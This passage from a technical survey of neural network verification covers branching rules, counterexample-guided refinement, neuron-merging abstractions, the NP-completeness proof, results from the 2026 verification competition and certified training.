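A verifier must first choose whether to split on inputs or neurons. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the same step would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead.

When a verifier splits inputs, the one with the widest range may not be the best choice, because it may have little effect on the output. For example, if a linear bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, where x₁ has a range of width 1 and x₂ a range of width 2, then x₁ can change the bound by 3 but x₂ can change it by only 0.2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends a rule that uses the linear bound to choose the input, although it does not always do better than splitting the widest one.

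To choose which neuron to split, a common rule called BaBSR uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the result. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's most promising candidates, tries each split, and keeps the one that improves the bound most. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the CIFAR-10 network, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and roughly halved the time.

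Neither rule uses the counterexample that made the proof fail. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use it to guide branch and bound, an idea taken from CEGAR. In their example, two neurons affect the output equally. Neuron A has inputs from −2 to 18, and neuron B from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split A. But if A receives 8 and B receives 0 at the spurious counterexample, the upper line overstates A's output by 1 and B's by 2, so B is the better choice.

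Their score multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound. A neuron scores zero unless the bound uses its upper line, because the verifier can already adjust the slope of a lower line, while only a split or a tighter range can improve an upper one. In the small network, the triangles allow the highest output at x = 0.5. There the upper line of neuron 1 is 0.25 too high, and neuron 2 scores zero because the bound uses its lower line. The rule therefore selects neuron 1, the neuron whose split works without clipping.

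Finding the worst point exactly would again require a linear program. Li and colleagues instead pick the corner of the input box where the linear bound is worst, but the worst point of the abstraction may lie elsewhere. In the small network with λ = 0.5, the bound is flat, so this shortcut returns x = −1. Neuron 1's upper line is exact there, and both neurons score zero.

They tested the rule inside α,β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks and one for handwritten digits (MNIST). The averages were:

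| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s |
| MNIST | 911 branches, 8.5 s | 996 branches, 9.6 s | 651 branches, 8.4 s |

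On average, the counterexample rule did better than BaBSR on two networks and worse on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four and was fastest on all but one. A few hard properties dominate these averages. On the Wide network, the counterexample rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of properties, but it was so much slower on some of the others that its average was worse.

Further tests suggest that the counterexample contributes only part of the benefit. When Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the centre of the input box instead of at the counterexample, the average number of branches rose only from 8 to 11 on the Deep network, but by about half on the Wide network. Ignoring the lower lines made a bigger difference. Among the Base network properties that both versions solved, the average was 43,855 branches when counting both kinds of error and 578 when counting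 only upper-line errors.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend FSB in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* by trying two splits in a row before choosing. They do this only for the first few levels of the search, where a bad choice matters most. Their rule for Marabou scores each split by ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons settled in the two cases. The score favours balanced splits, so settling five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while settling nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8.

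The trial splits can also produce facts that hold everywhere. If another neuron is on in both cases of a split, it must always be on, so Marabou never has to split it. Davis and colleagues could not use this in α,β-CROWN because tightening a neuron's range there can change the slope of its lower line and make later bounds looser.

With BaBSR as its basic rule, Marabou solved 30 of 235 problems in a set designed to cover broad regions of the input space. Adding lookahead raised this to 47, though some lookahead settings solved as few as 36. On another set, with a different basic rule, lookahead raised the number solved from 82 to 94, but it hardly changed the results on handwritten digits. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved problems that needed branching 15% to 24% faster on average, but it solved only two more of them. Lookahead adds a fixed overhead, so it suits hard problems. It increased the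 time for one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66.

### Refinement with star sets

Verifiers built on star sets refine by replacing triangle approximations with exact splits. nnenum tries several levels of abstraction and splits a ReLU only when they fail, and this fallback keeps it complete. NNV first searches for a counterexample by simulation, then tries a loose approximation, a tighter one and finally, where possible, an exact analysis. Ladner and Althoff (2023) refine without splitting, since every split means evaluating the network again. Their method chooses which neurons' approximations to tighten and repeats this until the output set no longer touches the unsafe region or the method reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

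These methods differ in how they choose what to refine. In *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, Link (2025) explains that nnenum makes the first approximate step exact, whether or not that step caused the failure. Link's method traces a spurious counterexample back through the network to the step that introduced it, and makes that step exact. The method remains complete and can be faster than an exact analysis of the whole network.

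Finding a useful counterexample is harder with star sets than with linear bounds, because the abstract analysis gives an unsafe output but no input that leads to it. Demarchi and Guidotti search for such an input by sampling around a starting point, moving to the sample whose output is closest to the unsafe one, and repeating. They then rank the neurons by the area of each neuron's triangle and by its relevance to the input found, and split on the highest-ranked neurons.

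Demarchi and Guidotti compared this with NeVer2's earlier rule, which uses only the triangle areas, on nine ACAS Xu cases that the triangles could not settle. Every method refined six neurons. The earlier rule proved all nine properties. The two counterexample-guided versions, which depend on random sampling, succeeded in 58 and 55 of 90 runs and were usually no faster. Demarchi and Guidotti suspect that the difference comes from the order in which neurons are chosen and refined. Refining a neuron in one layer changes the triangles in later layers. The earlier rule accounts for this by choosing neurons layer by layer, whereas the counterexample-guided versions choose all six in advance, using triangles that the first refinements make out of date.

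## Verifying a smaller network made by merging neurons

Elboher and colleagues shrink the network before verifying it, whereas the verifiers described so far keep every neuron and approximate what it computes. Their method merges neurons into a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, then passes that network to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier returns a counterexample that does not hold for the original network, the method splits a merged neuron and runs the verifier again.

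The method needs a query with a single output y and a forbidden condition of the form y > c. Adding a few neurons puts most other queries into this form. For example, to search for an input at which y₂ exceeds at least one of y₁ and y₃, one can add t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁), t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and z = t₁ + t₂. Then z > 0 exactly when the input meets that condition.

### Sorting the neurons

Merging two arbitrary neurons could lower the network's output for some inputs, and a proof about the merged network would then not apply to the original. The method therefore begins by rewriting the network so that each hidden neuron has two labels. A neuron is positive or negative according to the sign of its outgoing weights, which must all be the same. It is increasing if raising its value raises the network's output, and decreasing if lowering its value raises the output.

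Most neurons don't fit any class at first. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights 2 and −1 to increasing neurons and 4 to a decreasing one. The method replaces it with three copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it computes the same value as before, but it keeps only one of the outgoing weights. The copy with weight 2 is positive and increasing. The copy with weight 4 is positive and decreasing, because raising its value raises a decreasing neuron, which lowers the output. The copy with weight −1 is negative and decreasing. The next layer still receives the same sums, so the network's output does not change.

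The output neuron is increasing by definition, and the method works backwards from there, one layer at a time. The labels have four possible combinations, so the network grows at most fourfold. The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become 1,200 before merging starts.

### The merge rule

The method merges only neurons from the same layer and class. It adds their outgoing weights. For each incoming weight, it takes the larger of the two values if the neurons are increasing and the smaller if they are decreasing.

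To see why this never lowers the output, take two increasing neurons with incoming weights wₚ and w′ₚ, and let uₚ ≥ 0 be the values they receive from the previous layer. Then

Σ max(wₚ, w′ₚ)uₚ ≥ Σ wₚuₚ,

and the same holds for w′ₚ. ReLU preserves the order, so the merged neuron's value m is at least as large as either original value. Since its outgoing weights are sums, the next layer receives exactly what it would receive if both original neurons had the value m. Raising an increasing neuron cannot lower the output, so the merged network's output is at least as high as before. For decreasing neurons the argument runs the other way, with both values lowered.

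The argument requires uₚ to be non-negative. ReLU outputs always are, but the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which may be negative. At x = −1, two single-input neurons with weights −1 and −4 have the values 1 and 4, but a merged neuron with weight −1 has only the value 1. If the inputs have known lower limits, a developer can avoid this problem by shifting each input so that its lower limit is zero and adjusting the biases to match.

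Merging as far as the classes allow leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, or 24 in an ACAS Xu network. From then on, the method only splits merged neurons. Each split produces a network whose output lies between those of the original network and the previous abstraction. After at most 1,176 splits, the network is back to its unmerged form, for which no counterexample is spurious. The loop therefore ends, provided the verifier answers every query.

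Merging neurons does not shrink every network. For example, in N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the first neuron is positive and increasing and the second is negative and decreasing, so the method cannot merge them.

### Choosing which neuron to split off

Elboher and colleagues illustrate refinement with three positive, increasing neurons that read two non-negative inputs with the weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). Merging all three gives a neuron with the weights (4, −1). Suppose the outgoing weights are 5, 3 and 4. The original output is then

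5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

and the merged output is 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 0) the original gives 25 and the merged network gives 48. If the limit to prove is 31, (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample.

The refinement rule scores each original neuron by how much merging changed it. The score is the largest change in any of the neuron's incoming weights, multiplied by the change in the neuron's value at the counterexample. At the counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. The first neuron's weights changed by 3 and 1 and its value by 3, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. The second neuron's weights did not change, so it scores 0. The third neuron's weights both changed by 2 and its value by 2, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. The first neuron has the highest score, so the method splits it off and leaves the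 other two merged.

With the outgoing weights supposed above, we can check what each choice would have achieved:

| Neuron split off | Score | Abstract output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 33 |
| Second | 0 | 30 |
| Third | 4 | 40 |

The recommended split leaves the output at 33, so the counterexample remains and the method needs another round. Splitting off the second neuron would have removed the counterexample immediately, because that neuron's large weight of 4 inflated the other two neurons. But the second neuron scores zero because its weights are exactly the same as the merged neuron's. Elboher and colleagues say that one split may not be enough.

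The score also ignores the outgoing weights, so it doesn't measure how much a neuron's error affects the abstract output. Li and colleagues have evidence from branch and bound that this effect matters a great deal. When they weighted each neuron's error by the gradient of the real network instead of the neuron's coefficient in the abstract bound, the average number of branches on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 8 to about 311,000.

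The method can also start from a network that is only partly merged. It samples some inputs and stops merging as soon as one of them violates the property in the abstract network. This variant always merges the pair whose incoming weights differ least. In the example, the largest difference is 3 for the first and second neurons, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third, so it would merge the first and third and leave the second alone, which is the grouping that did best in the table.

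### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Elboher and colleagues were surprised to find in their experiments that merging as far as possible nearly always beat the sampling variant. They suggest that very coarse queries are so quick to solve that the extra rounds of refinement hardly matter. They then compared the version that merges as far as possible with Marabou, the verifier it calls, running alone. Each query had a 20-hour limit.

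| | Marabou alone | With merging |
|---|---|---|
| 90 queries on two properties: solved | 35 | 58 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 | 385 |
| 900 robustness queries: solved | 893 | 805 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 | 104 |

On the harder set of queries, merging made a large difference, even though the final networks were on average bigger than the originals. They could be bigger because the preparation had first enlarged the originals up to fourfold. Elboher and colleagues presume that the final networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

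The medians make the robustness results look better than they are, because they cover only queries that both versions solved, and half of those took Marabou 15 seconds or less. Merging sped up queries that were already easy but lost 88 answers. A developer who needs all 900 answers would do better with Marabou alone, or could try merging for a few seconds on each query and then switch to Marabou.

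### Freezing neurons and avoiding the fourfold growth

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, removed much of this overhead. They noticed that the merge rule depends only on whether a neuron is increasing or decreasing, so its outgoing weights can have different signs. In the earlier example, the copies with weights 4 and −1 are both decreasing and can stay together. The network then at most doubles in size.

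They added a second way to simplify the network, called freezing, which replaces an increasing neuron with its upper bound over the input set and a decreasing neuron with its lower bound. This constant then becomes part of the next layer's biases. Freezing can be more accurate than merging when two neurons have very different weights. In one of their examples, the true output is 5, merging raises it to 15, and freezing one neuron raises it only to 7. Their program, NARv, picks the neuron with the smallest typical value and either merges or freezes it, depending on which seems to lose less accuracy.

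Freezing can be applied to the small network N, but it doesn't help. With the second neuron frozen at 0, the output is ReLU(x), which reaches 1 and exceeds the limit of 0.6, so the program would have to restore the neuron and verify the original network.

Liu and colleagues also found that the order of merging matters when the neurons are in adjacent layers. Suppose two neurons feed two others, all increasing, with the weights 1 and 3 from the first and 4 and 2 from the second. Merging the later pair first keeps the larger weight from each earlier neuron, 3 and 4, and merging the earlier pair then adds them to give 7. Merging the earlier pair first adds the weights into each later neuron, giving 5 and 5, and merging the later pair then leaves a weight of 5. Both results are valid abstractions, but undoing the steps in an arbitrary order may produce an invalid one. NARv therefore records which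 steps depend on which, and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

They compared NARv with both versions of the 2020 method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each size of input change δ, with a limit of one hour per query:

| δ | Solved: NARv | Solved: 2020, sampling | Solved: 2020, full merging | Final hidden neurons, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 271, 860, 828 |
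| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 210, 882, 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 212, 887, 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 229, 884, 684 |

NARv performed almost as well as the changes grew, while the older method did much worse. NARv's final networks had fewer hidden neurons than the original 300, which neither version of the older method achieved here. The sampling variant solved more queries than full merging at every δ. Elboher and colleagues had found the reverse, so neither starting point is reliably better.

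Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with the verifiers it uses on larger networks. For a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons and changes of up to 0.05, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 queries within ten hours each, and NARv solved 20. For a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons and changes of up to 0.004, Marabou solved none of 12 queries and NARv solved 7. NARv was slower on the easiest digit queries, averaging 100 seconds to Marabou's 60. Planet, another exact verifier, already solved all the digit queries alone, but using it with NARv cut the average time by at least half.

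DeepAbstract, by Ashok and colleagues (2020), groups similar neurons with k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepAbstract is incomplete because it has no refinement step.

### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer before it. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) uses this structure to remove neurons without merging any. The method picks a layer deep in the convolutional part, computes bounds on its neurons, and cuts the connections that lead into them. Each of these neurons becomes an input that can take any value within its bounds. The method can then remove all earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. Refinement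 reconnects one or more neurons at a time and restores the parts of the network they depend on.

Cutting a connection loses the relation between neurons. For example, a network might copy an input x between −1 and 1 into two hidden neurons and subtract one from the other, so that the output is always 0. If the connection to one copy is cut and that copy becomes a free input between −1 and 1, the output can be as high as 2. The abstraction is still enough to prove that the output stays below 5, but checking a limit of 1 produces a spurious counterexample.

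Ostrovsky and colleagues tested the method on 900 robustness queries for three digit classifiers, which had 2,719 to 4,636 neurons when written out in full. It solved 1.13 times as many queries within an hour as Marabou alone, and took 15.7% less time on average on queries that both solved. The benefit came almost entirely from true properties, including 61 that Marabou could not prove in time. For false properties, the method often had to restore the entire network, because a small abstraction can prove that no violation exists but rarely yields a real one. In a fully connected network, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, disconnecting a few neurons would disconnect hardly any others.

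### Keeping work from one round to the next

The 2020 method starts each query from scratch after a refinement, even though the new network differs from the last one by a single neuron. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, carry over some of the case splits. Suppose Marabou has shown that the merged network has no violation when a certain increasing neuron is on, and a refinement then splits that neuron into A and B. Whenever A and B are both on, the merged neuron would have been on too, because its incoming weights are at least as large as theirs. So the refined network has no violation with both on, and when Marabou tries a case with A on, it only has to consider B off.

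This inference is valid only if the verifier has made the same splits in the same and earlier layers, and has already fixed every increasing neuron in later layers as on and every decreasing one as off. Using it also requires changing the verifier's code, whereas plain merging works with any existing verifier.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, the change reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the number of search states by 21.5%. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. Keeping the records took 82 seconds of the 885-second average, which explains some of the slower results.

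### Abstracting the property as well

A merged network's output can be far too high for every input, even when the original's output is well below the limit. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input x between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. The original network's output is 34x, at most 714, and the limit to prove is 800. The merged network computes 70x, which is at least 1,400, so every input is a spurious counterexample. The paper compensates by raising the limit for the merged network.

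Since the merged network's output is never below 1,400 and the original's is never above 714, merging adds at least 686 at every input. The method, called CEGARETTE, therefore raises the limit by 686, to 1,486. The merged network's maximum of 1,470 is below the new limit, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

But the bound of 714 had already proved the property. In general, a proof with a raised limit can only succeed when bounding the original network would have been enough. Let c be the limit, u an upper bound on the original output and l a lower bound on the merged output. CEGARETTE raises the limit to c + l − u if l is greater than u, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the merged output stays at or below the raised limit, then so does l, and l ≤ c + l − u means that u ≤ c. The raised limit can still help with false properties, by excluding some of the spurious counterexamples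 that hide a real one.

The experiments fit this reading. On the ACAS Xu robustness queries, Cohen and colleagues finished 397 with simple interval bounds, the same number as the 2020 method without any change to the limit. With a more precise method of bound propagation, they finished 851. Across all their benchmarks, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries and the 2020 method finished 1,618, though on one of three networks that classify digits, CEGARETTE finished fewer, 529 against 595. Cohen and colleagues credit the improvement to fewer spurious counterexamples, but they did not compare CEGARETTE with running the bounds alone.

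The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline, the 2020 method, whose results differ between papers. It timed out on 501 ACAS Xu robustness queries in this comparison but on only 116 of 900 in the residual-reasoning paper, although both papers describe 20 robustness properties on the same 45 networks, a two-hour limit and the same model of processor.

### Provable explanations

Merging is also used where one question requires many similar proofs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use it to explain why a network chose a particular class for an input. A set of input features, such as pixels, is a *sufficient explanation* if fixing their values keeps the class the same however the other features vary within a given distance. It is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient.

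A program can find a minimal explanation by starting with all the features fixed and trying to release them one by one. Each attempt is a verification query, so a digit image with 784 pixels needs 784 of them. Bassan and colleagues run each query on a merged network first and refine that network only when the query fails. A set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

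A construction by Ladner and Althoff merges neurons differently from the 2020 method. It combines neurons that behave alike on the given input set and encloses the resulting error in an interval, so the merged network returns a range for each class score. It doesn't require sorting or copying neurons beforehand. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this construction to produce proofs.

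Their worked example uses a simplified form of merging on a network with three features, three hidden neurons and two classes. The network chooses class 2 for the input (0, 1, 1), and the free features vary between 0 and 1.

| Features kept fixed | Network | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
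| 3 | all three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | first two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

The coarsest network is enough to release feature 1. Releasing feature 2 as well takes one refinement, and the program never needs the full network.

This approach reduced computing time by 41% for digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 56% for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit image, the average explanation had 204 features, compared with 409 when the program used only the original network. Two popular methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS, produced sufficient explanations for at most a quarter of the images, though Anchors took about a second or less. Even with the reduction in computing time, a guaranteed explanation for a traffic sign took almost three hours on average. An explanation with 204 of 784 pixels also leaves the reader a lot to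 interpret. The result depends on the order in which the program tries the features, so a "minimal" explanation is not necessarily the smallest possible.

### Why merging has not displaced branch and bound

Li and colleagues distinguish methods that simplify the network's structure from those that keep the structure and approximate the values passing through it. They place the leading complete verifiers in the second group. Merging neurons, which simplifies the structure, has several disadvantages compared with methods in that group.

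The error from merging neurons grows with the width of a layer. Suppose two increasing neurons each read 100 inputs, one with weights that alternate between 1 and −1 and the other with the signs reversed. When all the inputs are 1, each neuron's weighted sum is 0. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights for each input, which is always 1, so its sum is 100. Two neurons in a wide layer rarely have similar weights on every input, so this kind of error is hard to avoid.

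The 2020 merge rule also uses only the weights. Its result holds for every non-negative input to the merged layers, far more than a robustness query around one image requires, and it gets no tighter when the input set shrinks. Linear bounds do get tighter, and branch and bound takes advantage of this by using a different approximation in each case. Refining a merged network changes it for all inputs, including those for which the coarse version was already good enough.

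Bound propagation runs quickly on GPUs, but the merging experiments mostly used Marabou, and those on residual reasoning and CEGARETTE ran on a single processor core. The experiments show that merging can speed up a slow exact verifier. None of them ran α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier, on the merged networks, so they don't show whether merging would help it.

The two approaches are compatible because the verifier that receives the merged network can itself use branch and bound. Later methods combine them more closely. NARv needs bounds to decide what to freeze, the convolutional method needs them for its new inputs, and residual reasoning passes case splits from one merged network to the next. Liu and colleagues suggest trying a fast bounding method first and merging only if it fails. This would avoid preparing and refining an abstract network for easy queries, where merging has most often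 been slower than the verifier alone.

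## How large a network can be verified

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning verifier settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 queries about image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters.

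### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method.

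The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. For example:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. In the same way, ReLU(a + b − c − 1) outputs 1 only when the second clause fails. The network's first output is

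y₁ = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1),

which reaches 1 exactly when both clauses hold.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would make the translation incorrect, because setting every variable to ½ makes y₁ equal to 1 for any 3-SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one. Two more neurons per variable prevent this. They compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, and a second output y₂ sums this over all the variables. A counterexample is then a set of inputs from 0 to 1 with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

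A network with only k + 2v hidden neurons can encode a 3-SAT formula with v variables and k clauses, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification is no harder than the problems in NP, because knowing which neurons are on and off at a counterexample reduces the query to linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly. Both results assume exact arithmetic.

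NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual queries are easy. The competition includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. In 2026, four verifiers settled all 100, given about 100 seconds for each. NNV found a solution to each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the others unsatisfiable.

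### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

A verifier can avoid exponential time by never splitting into cases, but its bounds are then loose. The triangle that encloses an unstable ReLU is the smallest convex shape containing its graph, so no convex approximation that treats neurons separately can be tighter for the same input range. This is why no choice of slopes brought the bound for the two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) below 0.75.

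In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best layer-by-layer convex relaxation exactly for networks that classify digits and CIFAR photographs. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what faster relaxations could prove and what attacks could refute. The team concluded that this whole family of methods faces an inherent barrier to tight verification.

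Verifiers have since passed the barrier by splitting neurons into cases or by adding constraints that link several neurons, as cutting planes do. In the small network, the inputs of the two hidden neurons always differ by 0.5, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. Their outputs y₁ and y₂ therefore satisfy y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5, and this one inequality proves the property without any split.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier entered in the 2026 competition, shows what is possible without either improvement. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds with optimized slopes, but never splits. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winner proved on a benchmark of malware classifiers, 161 of 418 on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and none of 139 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The last comparison is unfair because the benchmark's designers had removed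 the images that plain linear bounds could handle.

### The competition and its results

Each competition query, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. The organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses either a machine with a graphics processor or one with 64 processor cores. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

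The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share. Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the number of benchmarks in the main track rose from 16 to 24. The 2025 scores come from Kaulen and colleagues:

| Place | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |
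| 3 | PyRAT, 1,228.4 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |
| 4 | CORA, 987.2 | NeuralSAT, 1,725.5 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimized slopes, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

A score near the maximum means a tool did about as well as any rival, even if all of them failed on many instances. But α,β-CROWN did settle 94% of the instances in the 2026 main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The older benchmarks have become easy. In 2017, Reluplex needed almost eight hours to prove property φ3 on 42 ACAS Xu networks. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

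These results flatter the tools somewhat, because teams can adapt their settings to the benchmarks beforehand. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings. The networks were 79 classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from earlier research, and each colour or brightness value could change by up to 0.012, about 3/255. For ReLU networks without pooling layers, the three verifiers that use graphics processors gave these results:

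| Images | Queries | Settled by at least one | Settled by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

Different verifiers often succeeded on different queries, so running several helps a developer more than the competition ranking suggests. Results also depended on the types of layer in the network. For digit networks with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each patch, the three verifiers between them settled only 128 of 400 queries.

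### What makes a query hard

Five benchmarks from the 2026 competition show how weakly difficulty depends on the number of parameters:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
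| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. The benchmark has only 18 queries, which range from changing a single pixel value to changing all 150,528. If only one value varies, the input set is a line segment, which a verifier can follow through the layers and cut wherever a neuron switches on or off. Each step takes a lot of computation because the network has 138 million parameters, but the input set is still only a line segment.

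In the transformer benchmark, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can change by up to 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Transformers also multiply values computed from the input by each other and use the softmax function, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it exactly linear in each, but no finite number of splits makes a product or a softmax exactly linear. The benchmark's designers had simplified the networks, which have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. They had also removed the easiest images, so the 62% success rate covers only the harder ones.

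One tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 transformer instances, but this is weak evidence that transformers have become easy to verify. The benchmark's designers had discarded the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed. The judges also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong or unsupported.

The drone benchmark shows that even a tiny network can be hard to verify. Its properties concern whether the controller returns the drone to a stable state. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true ones. The queries cover whole regions of the drone's possible states, whereas image queries usually cover small changes to one picture.

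A larger input set makes verification harder mainly by creating unstable neurons. If x lies between 0.6 and 1 in the two-neuron network, both neurons are always on and the output is exactly 0.5. With the same weights, extending the range down to 0.4 makes the second neuron unstable, and extending it below zero makes the first unstable as well.

The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 2 and 4, so that the neuron simply outputs z. The expression

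3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

has the same value but contains two unstable neurons. At z = 3, the triangles allow it to be as high as 3.5. SuperSimple proved 28 of the benchmark's 96 true properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which can split neurons, proved them all.

Errors in the bounds grow with depth because each layer's bounds are computed from those of the layer before. Suppose one layer turns a and b, each between −1 and 1, into a + b and a − b, and the next layer adds those two results. The true result is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. If this pattern repeats over 20 layers, the intervals become 1,024 times too wide. Zonotopes and linear bounds avoid this particular error, but they still lose precision at every unstable neuron, which widens the input ranges of later neurons.

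### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make verification easier by training for it. Ordinary training reduces the error on the training examples themselves. Certified training also reduces the error that bound propagation cannot rule out for nearby inputs. MTL-IBP, a leading method, minimizes a weighted sum:

(1 − w) × (loss at the worst input an attack finds) + w × (loss at the worst scores that interval bounds allow).

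The first term makes the network robust against known attacks. The second makes its robustness easier to prove, but a large weight w restricts what the network can learn.

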